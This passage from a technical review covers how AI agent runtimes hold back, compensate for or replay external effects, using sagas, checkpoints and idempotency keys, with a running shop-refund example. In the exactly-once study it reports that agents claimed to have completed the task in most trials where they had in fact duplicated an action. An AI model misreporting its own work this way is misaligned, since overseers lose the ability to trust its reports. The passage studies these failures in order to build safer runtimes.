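Atomix had 17 clean successes (57%). Checkpoint replay, which restores the agent's saved state and runs the steps again, had 16 (53%), a statistical tie. Five other recovery methods and an agent with no protection had clean success rates of 0% to 7%. With no faults, Atomix and most of the others succeeded on six of ten tasks, so the model itself caused many of the failures.

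Atomix and checkpoint replay remained tied in a larger comparison with 114 trials and a fault probability of 10%, where Atomix succeeded in 58.8% and checkpoint replay in 53.5%. Atomix's lead over the other methods depends on the kind of fault, and was largest when a tool acted but its reply was lost. In a test where the only fault was that some requests arrived twice, the unprotected agent did slightly better than Atomix (73% against 67%). When faults came in bursts of three, Atomix reached 67% and the unprotected agent 60%.

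A fault rate of 30% is far above what a shop should expect, and Mohammadi and colleagues describe it as a way to apply stress. They also wrote their own simplified versions of all the competing methods, so the results don't show how commercial products would perform.

### The thousand emails

Atomix and checkpoint replay differ much more when a task includes an email. Mohammadi and colleagues ran 500 trials in which the email was valid and 500 in which it should not be sent because the task was abandoned after a tool failure, a timeout, outdated information, a rejected check or the choice of a different plan. The table gives the results for the main methods.

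| Method | Invalid emails sent (of 500) | Valid emails sent (of 500) |
|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 | 500 |
| Checkpoint replay | 200 | 500 |
| Compensation alone | 400 | 500 |
| No protection | 500 | 500 |

Checkpoint replay sent invalid emails because it repeats calls after a failure or a timeout. Compensation came too late to stop the email. The valid emails are a control, because a runtime that never sent anything would also score 0 in the first column.

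Two other methods that hold the email until a final decision also sent no invalid emails, so the result comes from holding the email rather than from Atomix in particular. Mohammadi and colleagues claim that Atomix takes less effort, with about 17 lines of code per tool compared with roughly 30 and 50 for the other two, but those counts come from their own versions of the other methods.

All of this depends on the adapters describing each tool correctly. When the researchers deliberately gave the email the wrong class, 300 of the 500 invalid emails went out. In a separate test, adapters that named too few resources caused 66 violations of the shop's rules in 200 trials. Naming too many caused none, though it makes agents wait for each other unnecessarily. A developer who isn't sure which resources a tool affects should therefore list too many rather than too few.

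### Several agents at once

In another test, four agents worked on the same order, some to cancel it and others to change its address. Without coordination, they committed about five conflicting changes per run. Atomix prevented all of them in 100 runs. A single lock on the whole workflow also prevented them, but it made agents wait 112 milliseconds on average, and 45 milliseconds even when they worked on different orders. When Mohammadi and colleagues removed only the check for outdated reads, the conflicts returned.

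Another test combined faults, conflicting agents and emails. At a fault rate of 30%, Atomix finished 65% of runs cleanly, again tying with three other methods, which finished 62% or 63%. Checkpoint replay fell to 25%. The main case for Atomix is that it did about as well as the best method in each test without long waits, rejected work or much extra code.

The software added less than eight microseconds per step, which is negligible compared with the time a language model call takes. It runs as a single program on one computer and produced no duplicate effects in 200 simulated crashes. Mohammadi and colleagues do not guarantee this for a system spread over several machines, which a large shop would have.

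### Where holding back fails

A held call returns only a notice that the request is queued, and some tasks can't continue without the actual result. For example, the shop's agent may have to give the customer a payment reference, which only the payment company can create once it has received the request. The shop then has to either let the call through before the review or make the agent wait for the reviewer.

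Atomix avoids this for reservations by making them immediately, but outsiders then see them before the task is final. For example, another guest might find the hotel full and book elsewhere, and not come back when Atomix cancels its room an hour later. The frontier rule can't prevent this because it controls only work that passes through Atomix, and the hotel's other guests book by other routes.

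An agent's own actions can also take effect before they are confirmed if a tool bypasses the runtime. For example, an agent allowed to run any command could send an email from the command line without calling the email tool. Cordon limits this risk by running commands in an isolated environment with network access blocked by default, and it rejects or flags tools whose effects it can't observe.

Effects triggered by an outside service are harder to hold back. Many order systems automatically email the customer when someone cancels an order. The agent's own email could still be waiting in the outbox when the order system sends its cancellation notice at 2:01 pm. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, look for such unexpected effects by comparing the changes an action made with the ones that were approved. But a comparison made after the call can't recall an email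 that has already been sent. To prevent that email, the shop would have to switch off automatic notices or hold back the cancellation as well as the agent's email.

Even an approved set of actions can go wrong on release. At 6 pm the runtime has to send one request to the payment company and another to the email service, and it can't guarantee that both succeed or both fail. If it sends the email first and the payment company then refuses the refund, the customer has received a false statement. The shop should therefore request the refund first and send the email last, since a missing email is easy to send later. With two payments to different people, neither order is safe, because the second payment can fail after the first has gone through.

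When a release fails partway, Atomix retries a limited number of times, then stops and records which effects went out and which did not. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that a runtime can't prevent partial releases by itself. The outside services would have to let it prepare an action and confirm it later. Card payments often work this way, since a shop can reserve money on a card and collect it afterwards, but ordinary email has no separate confirmation step.

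## Compensating for effects that have already happened

The shop in the wrong-order example did not delay any of its actions. Its refund request went out at 2 pm, so when the reviewer rejected the cancellation at 6 pm, the shop could only take further actions to offset the first ones. In the 1980s, database researchers worked out how to organize such corrections for work that took too long to run as a single transaction.

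### How a saga works

Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described the *saga* in 1987. It splits a long piece of work into smaller transactions, T₁ to Tₙ, each of which commits by itself. Developers write a compensating transaction for each one, C₁ to Cₙ. If every step succeeds, the system runs:

T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

If step Tⱼ fails, the database discards that step, and the system compensates for the earlier ones:

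T₁, …, Tⱼ₋₁, Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₁

A saga may end in either of these ways, but it must not stop halfway.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies the idea to a holiday with five bookings: a flight from San Francisco to Berlin, a hotel there, a train to Cologne, a second hotel and the flight home. If the Cologne hotel is full, the system cancels the train, then the Berlin hotel, then the outbound flight.

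Each step of a saga commits separately, so outsiders can see and use its result before the saga ends, as with Atomix's reservations. But this also means that nobody has to lock the hotel's records while the other bookings go through, and one failure doesn't force a database to cancel other people's unfinished transactions.

The compensations run in reverse order because a later step may build on an earlier one. Suppose an agent lowers the price of a lamp from $200 to $180, and then to $150. C₁ sets the price back to $200, and C₂ sets it back to $180. Running C₂ and then C₁ restores the original $200, while running C₁ first would leave the price at $180. The order doesn't matter for unrelated steps.

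### Why a compensation is not an inverse

A compensation only has to reach a state that the people involved can accept, even if it differs from the original. An exact inverse C of a step T would restore the original state *s*, so that C(T(*s*)) = *s*.

Suppose a shop charges a customer $400 by mistake and refunds it three days later. The charge and refund cancel out on the customer's statement, but the card company may keep a $10 fee for the original payment. The customer went three days without the $400 and may have missed a rent payment. Even after the refund, they know that the shop makes such mistakes.

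Compensation does not always return a workflow to its original state, although Chang and Geng write that it does. They compensate for a flight by cancelling it "with applicable fees". If the cancellations cost $300 of their traveller's $5,000 budget, $4,700 is left for the second attempt, and the traveller may no longer be able to afford the original itinerary.

### The wrong order, step by step

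The shop's agent took three steps that changed something outside it. The table shows how the shop could compensate for each at 6 pm.

| Step at 2 pm | Compensation at 6 pm | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| T₁: cancel order 5817 | C₁: reopen the order, or buy the same lamps from another supplier | A later delivery, and perhaps a higher price for the shop |
| T₂: refund $400 | C₂: withdraw the request if the payment company still allows it, otherwise ask the customer to pay again | Fees, and a customer who may refuse |
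| T₃: email the customer | C₃: send a correction | Anything the customer did in the meantime |

Running these in strict reverse order would be a mistake. The shop would send the correction before it knew whether it still had the lamps, then ask the customer for $400, and only then try to reopen the order. If another buyer had taken the lamps, the customer would have paid for goods the shop couldn't deliver.

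The shop should instead reserve the lamps first, then settle the money, and finally write to the customer with the result. It can send a short warning at once ("We cancelled the wrong order, please don't buy the lamps elsewhere yet"), because the customer could buy replacements at any moment. The right sequence of compensations therefore depends on what each one requires, as well as on the sequence of the original steps.

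The shop still has to cancel order 5871, the one the customer had asked about, and this affects what it should do about the $400 it has already refunded. If order 5871 also cost $400, the shop owes the customer what it has already paid, so it can leave the refund in place and correct its books. If order 5871 cost $250, the customer owes the shop $150. A program that reversed each step mechanically would first demand the $400 back and then refund the price of order 5871.

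### What to record at the time of the action

If the information needed for a compensation isn't saved at 2 pm, when saving it is easy, it may be impossible to find at 6 pm. The shop's log would need at least the following.

| | Cancellation of order 5817 | $400 refund |
|---|---|---|
| Prior value, and the change made | "Paid, awaiting dispatch"; the stock count rose by 2 | Nothing refunded before; $400 now |
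| The service's identifier for the effect | The entry number in the order database | The payment company's refund number |
| Compensation, and its deadline | Reopen the order while the lamps are unsold | Withdraw the request before 3 pm; after that, ask the customer |

Chang and Geng's longer list also includes the inputs and outputs of each operation, the model's reasons for choosing it, whatever the compensation requires, and the links between bookings. These links show which other bookings a change affects. For example, a delayed flight affects the hotel for that night but perhaps not the train four days later.

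A compensating call often needs the identifier of the original action, which is easy to overlook. For example, a tool that cancels a flight needs the confirmation reference from the booking response. A description such as "the $400 refund to this customer" may match two refunds, leaving the shop to guess which one to withdraw.

The runtime should create the record before it sends the request. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that logs each tool call as "pending", runs the tool, and then changes the entry to "completed" or "failed". If the runtime crashes in between, the pending entry marks a call that may have taken effect and need handling. The service's identifier arrives only with the reply, so the record should also include the idempotency key the shop sent, which may be the only way to look up the refund.

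### When the compensation itself goes wrong

A compensation is another action on an outside system, so it can fail in all the ways the original could. If the reply to a charge gets lost and the runtime retries the charge, the customer may pay twice.

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, measured how often ordinary agents make this kind of mistake. They ran two small language models on 12 workflows, such as renewing a subscription or sending a wire transfer. Each trial had a fault-free run and a run in which the change went through but the reply was lost. The agents completed 83.5% of the fault-free runs. In the trials where they completed the fault-free run, they recovered from the lost reply only 46.7% of the time.

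Agents that simply repeated the call duplicated an effect in 53.3% of trials. Idempotency keys lowered this only to 45.4%, because just three of the 12 services recognized them. On those three, agents produced no duplicates, and the success rate for wire transfers rose from 65% to 100%. The shop therefore gains little from attaching a key to a compensation unless the service recognizes it. If the service doesn't, the runtime has to look up the current state before it tries again. RAC first responds to a temporary error by repeating the call, and Perera and colleagues mention no key for that repeat.

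The runtime also has to check that the action took effect before compensating for it. If the payment company never received the refund request, reversing the $400 refund would charge the customer for money they never got.

Some compensations can't succeed however often the runtime retries them. The deadline may have passed, or the customer may refuse to pay. A saga has no compensation for a compensation, so a person has to take over. In RAC's published pseudocode, the rollback stops at the first compensation that fails and reports the error. If the railway refused to cancel the train to Cologne, the Berlin hotel and the flight would stay booked, although the system could still have cancelled both. Continuing with every compensation that doesn't depend on the failed one would be better. Sah and colleagues list a fault during compensation as one of five points at which things can go wrong,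 but their experiments cover only three of the other four and don't test this one.

Later changes by other people cause subtler errors. The cancellation raised the stock of lamps from 0 to 2. If a delivery of ten more arrives at 5 pm, the count is 12. Restoring the old value of 0 would erase the delivery from the count, while subtracting 2 gives the correct count of 10. If the sales agent has sold the two lamps and nothing has arrived, subtracting 2 gives −2, which at least makes it obvious that the shop has promised lamps it doesn't have. The record should therefore contain the change as well as the prior value. Subtraction doesn't work for a delivery address, so the program has to check for later edits before restoring the old one, as it would with a file.

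### Three ways to choose the compensation

Companies already use sagas in workflow products. Chang and Geng give the examples of Amazon's Step Functions and Microsoft's Azure Logic Apps, where developers lay out the steps in advance and can write a compensation for each. An agent decides on its steps as it goes, so something has to choose the compensations without knowing the whole sequence beforehand. SagaLLM, RAC and STRATUS, a system for repairing cloud services (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025), choose them in different ways.

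| System | Source of the compensation | What sets it off |
|---|---|---|
| SagaLLM | A plan that a language model writes before the work starts | A step fails, or a validation check rejects its result |
| STRATUS | A stack of executed actions, each with its earlier state | The repair crashes the system or makes its health worse |
| RAC | Pairs of tools, such as "book flight" and "cancel flight", applied to a log | A tool reports an error that retries and alternatives can't fix |

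In SagaLLM, a language model drafts several itineraries and the traveller picks one. The system turns the chosen itinerary into a saga, with a compensating action and a validation rule for each booking. When a booking fails, the system compensates for the affected bookings and replans that part of the trip. Separate checking agents, each working from a short text, compare the new plan with the original constraints.

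Chang and Geng tested the design in March 2025 on four planning problems and compared it with four language models working alone. In one problem, friends had to reach a wedding by 3 pm, and at 1 pm an accident tripled travel times near the airport. In response, DeepSeek R1 planned for Pat to leave for the airport at 1:05, though he had already arrived there at 12:40. A model that loses track of what has happened can't choose the right compensation, which is a good reason to keep the record outside the model.

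The tests provide much less evidence about compensation itself. They are case studies that report no success rates, and "compensation" in them means revising a timetable. Nobody booked anything, so no cancellation could fail or cost money.

**STRATUS.** The agents in STRATUS look for faults in a cloud system, diagnose them and try to repair them. Before each attempt, the repair agent saves the current state. It then runs up to 20 commands and compares the severity of the problem before and after. The severity of a state *s* is a weighted sum:

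μ(*s*) = w₁·|A| + w₂·|V| + w₃·|L|

A is the set of active alerts, V the set of broken service commitments, and L the set of machines out of action. The attempt's changes are kept if the severity is no higher than before. Otherwise an undo agent takes the actions off the stack, latest first, and restores the state saved with each. In one of the paper's examples, a faulty software image raises the severity from 15 to 30, and the undo agent brings it back to 15.

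With OpenAI's GPT-4o, STRATUS solved nine of 13 repair problems in AIOpsLab, a test environment with simulated cloud failures. It solved three when it could retry without undoing failed attempts, and two when it could not retry. Undoing helped because each failed repair otherwise left the system worse for the next attempt. On a second benchmark, ITBench, STRATUS solved nine of 18 problems both with and without undo. In eight of the 18, restarting the faulty component was enough to clear the fault, so there was little damage to undo. STRATUS was also slow, averaging 812 seconds per AIOpsLab problem compared with 223 for the best competing agent.

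STRATUS relies more on restoring the earlier state than on compensating for changes. The cloud platforms it works on keep a written description of how the system should look and continually adjust the system to match, so writing back the old description undoes most changes. Its developers turn some deletions into moves to a backup disk and forbid any action that can't be undone. Under that rule, the shop's agent could have changed settings but not sent an email.

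Chen, Pan and colleagues prove that the severity never rises above its starting value in any "externally visible" state, meaning one visible to the other agents. But a customer whose request failed while the severity stood at 30 would have noticed. The proof also assumes that the undo is exact and that only one agent changes the system at a time, which is reasonable for 20 commands but not for a shop's stock over four hours.

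STRATUS has been tested only on benchmarks. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud reliability, lists four other agent systems that run cloud services in production, but all the reports come from the operators that built them, and nobody has independently repeated the results.

**Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)** wraps around an existing agent and logs its tool calls. When a call fails, RAC retries it if the error looks temporary, then prompts a language model for an alternative tool. If neither works, it runs the compensation for each completed call in the log, from latest to earliest. It then reports what it has undone to the agent, which continues from there.

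Developers can declare the pairs in the agent's settings. RAC also adds a field to the Model Context Protocol's tool descriptions, so that whoever writes a tool can name its counterpart once for all agents. If nobody has declared a pair, RAC uses a language model to find one. If that fails too, it treats the tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues defend this default with the example of a print command, which has no counterpart but shouldn't stop the agent. But the shop's email has no counterpart either, and RAC would treat it as harmless. *Can You Undo It?* instead assumes that an unlabelled tool is irreversible, which is safer when the tool can reach a customer.

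Perera and colleagues compared RAC with SagaLLM and with a plain agent, mostly using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In simulated customer service for an airline and a shop, RAC and SagaLLM both scored 97% or more, while the plain agent scored 82% for the airline and 90% for the shop. Agents could also score by handing a case to a person. In telephone support, SagaLLM scored 100% but completed only 2% of the tasks itself, while RAC completed 99%.

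The more interesting tests involved failures that the instructions hadn't mentioned. Each system had three attempts at each task.

| Task | RAC | SagaLLM | Agent with recovery instructions | Plain agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine breaks down temporarily | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| A machine breaks down for good | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| The third of three flight bookings always fails, so the agent has to cancel the other two | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

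Three attempts are too few to rank the systems with any confidence. Perera and colleagues couldn't get SagaLLM's published code to run and got no reply from its developers, so they tested a version they had repaired themselves. Some of their results are also inconsistent. One table shows RAC succeeding in all three attempts at the Thanksgiving-dinner problem, while another shows only one success. On the flight task, the results list 15 compensations for RAC, although three attempts required only six.

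### Letting the model decide, or the log

Perera and colleagues argue that recovery from a failure shouldn't depend on a language model's reasoning. By the time something goes wrong, the model's context is full of errors and retries, and a mistake can leave a forgotten booking in place. A program that works through a log makes no such mistakes and takes little compute or time. On the wedding problem, RAC used about 10,000 tokens and 15 seconds per attempt, compared with 250,000 tokens and 646 seconds for SagaLLM. When they removed SagaLLM's limits on the task with the permanent breakdown, it went through ten rounds of planning and some 34,000 needless compensations before it stopped.

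However, a log shows what happened, not what to do now. A model given the customer's message could infer that the shop should leave the refund in place and count it towards order 5871. Chang and Geng similarly suggest that when a flight is delayed, changing the hotel dates may be better than cancelling the hotel. RAC currently rolls back everything in the run, though Perera and colleagues acknowledge that undoing only part of it would be useful. The developers of STRATUS are exploring whether a model could choose which actions on the stack to undo.

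Better models may also make the log less necessary. The plain agent handled the permanent breakdown all three times with GPT-5.4, but never with the weaker model. However, every system failed the flight task with GPT-5.4, including RAC, which had succeeded twice with Gemini.

The experiments don't cleanly separate the two approaches, because RAC also relies on a model. In most tests, RAC asked the model to find the pairs. Perera and colleagues also tried hand-written pairs on seven tasks, and RAC succeeded in all 21 attempts. SagaLLM keeps a permanent log of executed actions. That log should be used to establish which effects exist, but the choice of compensation depends on how much has changed since. A few seconds after a failed booking, little has changed, and reversing the steps mechanically is usually right. After four hours, the lamps may be gone and the customer may have bought others,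 so a model or a person should propose the compensation, and a fixed program should carry it out using the recorded identifiers.

### A verdict that comes after the run

SagaLLM, STRATUS and RAC start compensation only in response to events that happen while the agent is still working. The shop's agent finished without an error, and a person objected four hours later. None of the experiments included a successful run that someone rejected after it had ended.

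*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) comes closer to the shop's case. In its design, a company's policy can intervene in six ways, one of which is rolling back a committed effect, so a rollback doesn't have to start with a technical error. Tallam measured only the core of the policy software, without a live agent. Rollback of any kind is rare in this research, appearing in 27 of the 435 works counted in *Always-On Agents*.

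To use one of these systems for late verdicts, the shop would first have to keep the log for longer. The systems need the log only until a run succeeds, but the shop needs it until the reviewer has decided and customers can no longer reasonably complain, which might take a month. The log contains names, orders and payments, so keeping it longer creates a privacy risk. Deleting a customer's data at their request could also remove the identifier that a compensation needs.

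The permissions may have expired too. Well-run companies give an agent access only for a short time, and in Tallam's design an expired permission no longer counts. At 6 pm the runtime may therefore be able to identify exactly which refund to withdraw but lack permission to withdraw it. The shop could issue a new permission when the reviewer gives the verdict, valid only for the listed compensations. This would be better than extending the agent's access for a month, since *Always-On Agents* warns of stored credentials that still work long after the user meant them to lapse.

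The reviewer also has to be able to reject one action without rejecting the rest of the run. If the support agent handled 30 customers in the same run and made one mistake, rolling back the run would reopen 29 orders that buyers wanted cancelled. The verdict should list the log entries that were wrong, which here are the cancellation, refund and email for order 5817.

Finally, other runs may have acted on the results of the mistake. RAC keeps a separate log for each agent, so the support agent's log doesn't include the sales agent's 3:10 pm sale of the freed lamps. To find that sale, the shop has to search all its logs for later actions on the same stock. It could then cancel the sale, but the second buyer has done nothing wrong and has already given up an order elsewhere. If another supplier has two of the lamps for $430 in total, the shop can buy them for the first customer and leave the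 sale alone, so that both customers get their lamps.

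## Resetting the agent when the outside world cannot be reset

Restoring an agent from a checkpoint changes only the agent, unlike withdrawing a refund or buying replacement lamps, which the shop does to change something in the outside world. If an engineer restores the support agent at 6 pm from a checkpoint taken at 1:55 pm, all the external effects of its actions remain, and the agent may treat the customer's request as new and handle it again.

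Restoring an agent after a crash saves it from repeating hours of work, and restoring can also clear out a muddled conversation. It is a weak remedy for mistakes. In their study of long agent runs, Wang and colleagues used a language model to judge whether restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 95 failed runs. By these judgements, it would have been enough in 35, while in 56 others the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the restored agent would have repeated it. In 92 of the runs the agents changed nothing on shared or outside systems, so restoring would probably be enough even less often for agents that make payments or send messages.

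### What a checkpoint includes

*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 systems that save checkpoints for agents and found three checkpoint scopes. The table gives one product for each.

| Scope | Product | What it saves | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework state | LangGraph, a library for building agents as a series of steps | The conversation, intermediate results and pending steps, after every step | Files the agent has changed, and running programs |
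| Workspace files | Cline, a coding agent | All files in the project, after each file change or typed command | Running programs, installed software, and files outside the project |
| Whole machine | E2B, which provides isolated cloud machines for agents | The machine's disk and memory, including running programs, whenever the developer's code requests it | Anything stored elsewhere, which can include the agent's own conversation |

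A larger scope costs more time and storage, and even the largest leaves out the payment company's records and the customer's inbox.

### Five mismatches after a restore

A restore can bring back every saved item correctly and still leave the agent in a situation that never existed. Wu and colleagues describe five such mismatches. An attacker can provoke some of them, but all five can happen by accident.

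The checkpoint may lack internal state that the agent needs. Suppose an agent checks a configuration file and notes that it is valid. The server then crashes and rebuilds the file from its original template, but the note survives in the checkpoint, so the agent installs the rebuilt file even though nobody has checked it.

A checkpoint can also contain *inconsistent parts*, saved at different moments. For example, Cline lets its user restore the files, the task history or both. If the agent fixes a security hole, runs the tests and notes that they passed, and the user then restores only the files, the unfixed code comes back but the note remains.

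In the meantime, the outside world may have changed. If an agent saves a list of employees who may receive confidential documents and one employee then leaves the company, the restored agent sends the next document to the old list. Vague wording in the saved state adds to this problem. Wu and colleagues found 1,357 expressions whose meaning depended on circumstances outside the checkpoint, including "now" (222 times) and "current state" (178 times). If the shop's agent saved the note "refund the latest order", it may choose a different order after a restart. Wu and colleagues recommend saving the actual time, version or identifier instead.

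The restored agent repeats the work it did after the checkpoint and may choose differently the second time. In one of the paper's examples, an agent tests new software with a random sample of the available tests. It finds a defect but crashes before saving the result. After the restart, it draws another sample, misses the defect and releases the software.

Finally, the restored agent may have no record of an effect that persists in the outside world (a *forgotten effect*). For example, an agent might request a new access key from a cloud service, crash before saving the key's identifier, and request another key after the restart. The first key still works, but nobody is tracking it.

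### How often the mismatches occur

Wu and colleagues took 347 tasks from two public benchmarks, mostly command-line work, and ran each on five systems, for a total of 1,735 runs. Besides the three products above, they tested CrewAI, which saves framework state, and Hermes, which saves workspace files. They picked one checkpoint at random from each run, restored it and looked for mismatches. The table shows how many of each system's 347 runs were affected.

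| Mismatch | LangGraph | CrewAI | Hermes | Cline | E2B | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing internal state | 300 | 328 | 254 | 284 | 0 | 67.2% |
| Inconsistent parts | 0 | 0 | 240 | 249 | 0 | 28.2% |
| Changed outside world | 99 | 0 | 44 | 0 | 55 | 11.4% |
| Different choice on replay | 228 | 276 | 220 | 275 | 175 | 67.7% |
| Forgotten effect | 17 | 7 | 11 | 4 | 1 | 2.3% |

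E2B avoided missing and inconsistent state because it saves the disk and the memory at the same moment. Even so, its agents made a different choice on replay in about half the runs.

The low rate of forgotten effects should not reassure the shop, because few of the benchmark tasks made lasting changes to an outside service, while the shop's support agent makes them for nearly every customer.

The high rates also need to be read with care, because Wu and colleagues counted any mismatch that could alter the task's outcome, whether or not it did harm. A random checkpoint is also often older than the latest one, which a crashed system would normally use. Language-model agents did most of the analysis, though the researchers checked all the cases by hand and agreed with 98.7% of the reported mismatches.

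### The second payment

A shop can lose money when its agent has no record of an action it already took, even if everyone decided correctly. Suppose the agent has found the correct order, 5871, and a manager has to approve a $400 refund. The agent's framework saves a checkpoint after each completed step, and requesting the refund and storing the receipt are one step.

| Time | What happens | Latest checkpoint | Refunds at the payment company |
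|---|---|---|---|
| 2:00 pm | The manager approves the refund | Approved, not yet paid | None |
| 2:01 pm | The agent requests the refund, and the payment company makes it | Approved, not yet paid | $400 |
| 2:02 pm | The agent crashes before it stores the receipt | Approved, not yet paid | $400 |
| 2:05 pm | The runtime restarts the agent from the checkpoint | Approved, not yet paid | $400 |
| 2:06 pm | The agent sees an approved refund that is still to be paid, and requests it | Approved, not yet paid | $800 |
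| 2:07 pm | The agent stores the new receipt | Paid, $400 | $800 |

Wu and colleagues produced this fault in LangGraph with an invoice payment. The checkpoint was an accurate copy of the agent's state at 2:00, and the approval was genuine. The agent's final records show one refund of $400, so a reviewer who reads only those records will find nothing wrong. If the payment system had accepted the approval only once, the second refund would not have gone through.

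Saving "paid" before making the payment replaces the risk of a repeated payment with the risk of a missing one. If the agent crashes between the two steps, it restarts with a record of a refund it never made, and the customer gets nothing. Wu and colleagues tried both orders on 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources, and interrupted each one between the action and the save. Acting before saving led to a wrong recovery in 90 workflows, and saving before acting in 93. The interruption always came at the worst moment, so these figures don't measure how often crashes cause such errors.

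The agent could instead ask the payment company whether the refund exists before it tries again. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026), which introduced the LIMBO benchmark, tested nine models on failed requests of this kind. When the service had acted and only its reply was lost, the strongest models checked first and almost never repeated the action (0.5% of trials). When the request was still on its way, they checked, found nothing and sent another. Both requests then took effect in 56% of trials. The agent reported that it had completed the task in 90% of all trials with a duplicate.

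Li also proves that checking the service's records can't solve this problem in general. Suppose a request times out. It may be lost, or it may take effect after a delay δ. If it is lost, an agent that always finishes its task within some time *T* must send a new request within that time. If the request is only delayed, the agent sees exactly the same thing until the effect appears in the service's records, which may lag by a time λ. So the agent sends a new request in this case too, which creates a duplicate whenever δ > *T* + λ. Waiting helps only if the service guarantees a maximum delay, and few do.

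### Where the idempotency key must come from

An idempotency key solves both problems if the repeated request carries the same key as the original, but a restored agent often sends a different one. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to transfer $500 to Bob. The model makes up a reference number, which the bank uses to recognize duplicates. The transfer goes through, the agent crashes, and the framework restores a checkpoint from before the transfer. The model then makes up a new reference number, so the bank treats the request as a new transfer, and Bob receives $1,000 in total. Turning off the deliberate randomness in the model's output doesn't reliably prevent this, because tiny rounding differences in the hardware can still change the text.

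Zheng and colleagues tested the fault with Claude Code running the model Qwen3-32B and a simulated bank. The agent made a duplicate transfer in all ten trials in which they restored a checkpoint, and in none of the ten trials without a restore. The bank's check for duplicates worked as designed but did not prevent these duplicates. The test was small and used only one model, but the contrast is hard to explain by chance.

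Li's results also suggest that the model shouldn't be responsible for the key. When every service accepted keys, agents used them in 98% of trials. In each of the few remaining duplicates, the agent had left the key out of its first attempt or changed it for the retry. When a program outside the model attached the keys, 99% of trials ended with each action done exactly once. Li tested retries within a single run, where the model could still see the key it had used. A restored model would presumably do worse because it can't see that key.

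The runtime therefore has to supply the key. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes computing it from the action:

*k* = hash(agent, type of action, content of the request, time period)

A hash is a short code that is always the same for the same input, so the runtime can recompute the key after a crash without having saved it. But the key changes if the restored model rephrases the request or if the restart falls in the next time period. Longer periods make the second problem less likely, but then the service may treat two genuine refunds with the same wording as one.

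It is safer to derive the key from something the checkpoint already contains. In the refund example, the runtime could use the manager's approval number, which it saved at 2:00. The request at 2:06 would then carry the same key as the one at 2:01, and the payment company would return the result of the first refund. The runtime could also generate a random key if it saves the key before sending the request, as Cordon does in its outbox. Generating the key within the payment step isn't enough, because the restarted agent would repeat that step and get a new key.

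A stable key also protects the shop if the restored model changes the amount. The billing service in Li's tests, modelled on the payment company Stripe, rejects a request that reuses a key with different details. But the service must keep the key on record for as long as the shop might restore an old checkpoint, or it will treat the repeated request as new.

### Replaying the result or starting a new branch

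Sometimes the operator wants the restored agent to do something different. An engineer may have gone back to 2:00 because the agent refunded a customer $400 instead of $250. The runtime then has to distinguish an accidental repeat from a deliberate change.

Zheng and colleagues propose ACRFence, which records every irreversible tool call in a log outside the checkpoint. After a restore, a small language model compares each new call with the log. It ignores details that naturally vary, such as reference numbers and times, and looks at those that show the call's purpose, such as the amount and the recipient. If the new call has the same purpose as an earlier one, ACRFence returns the recorded result without contacting the service. If the purpose differs, ACRFence blocks the call, shows the earlier one and requires the agent to start a new branch explicitly.

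In the shop, a repeated request for $400 would return the original receipt, and a request for $250 would be blocked until someone had seen that $400 had already been refunded. A new branch doesn't cancel the old refund, so if the customer should have $250 in total, the shop has to recover $150 rather than pay another $250.

Zheng and colleagues have not built ACRFence, so the ten duplicates are evidence of the fault, but the remedy is untested. They acknowledge that the comparing model could misjudge a call. For instance, it might mistake a second, genuine $400 refund to the same customer for a repeat. The rule also works only if the result was recorded. If the agent crashes before the reply arrives, as it might have at 2:01, the runtime still has to find out from the payment company what happened.

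The underlying fault also occurs outside laboratories. Zheng and colleagues found user reports of related problems in all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed, including duplicate emails from CrewAI and repeated charges in n8n, a workflow automation tool. These reports can't show how common the problem is, but they show that it occurs without an attacker.

### A contract for resuming

Developers could plan for repeated work if they knew when a framework would repeat it. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, found that frameworks' documentation is contradictory on this point and proposed a "resume contract" of six properties that any framework could be tested against.

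| Property | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Prefix continuation | The run continues from the last state it saved |
| Effect exactly-once | Each effect happens at most once on a branch, whatever interruptions occur |
| Fork determinism | If someone returns to a decision and gives a new answer, the new branch follows that answer |
| Checkpoint validity | The framework refuses to save data that breaks its own format |
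| Consume-once | A pending question accepts one answer, and a repeated delivery has no effect |
| Recovery determinism | Two recoveries from identical records skip and repeat the same steps |

Fork determinism and consume-once can conflict. Suppose the manager's "yes" reaches the framework twice. The action should run again if the manager deliberately started another branch, but not if the network delivered the same message twice. Khan proves that no framework can handle both cases correctly if the messages look identical. The contract therefore requires a way to mark a message as the start of a new branch, much as ACRFence does for tool calls.

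Khan wrote the contract as a model in TLA+, a language for describing every step a system may take. A checking program went through all the states the model could reach, 59 in a small version and about 7.4 million in a larger one, and found no violation. A separate proof extends this result to models of any size. Khan also added known faults to the model to see what would break. With a fault that restarts a run from its first task, for example, the checker found a repeated effect in four steps.

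These checks show that a system can have all six properties together, but not that any existing framework does. A framework that refused to resume anything would satisfy all six, so Khan also required that a run eventually be able to finish.

### How five frameworks behaved

Khan tested five frameworks with fixed programs instead of language models, so any failure had to come from the framework. Khan counted the effects using a record kept outside the framework. The table gives the results for the versions current in July 2026.

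| Framework | Prefix continuation | Effect exactly-once | Fork determinism | Checkpoint validity | Consume-once | Recovery determinism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | After a pause, but not after a crash | No | No | Only if answers arrive one at a time | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows (two-step pattern) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not tested |
| CrewAI (checkpoint feature) | No | No | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
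| AutoGen AgentChat | Not tested | Yes | Not tested | Yes | Yes | Not tested |
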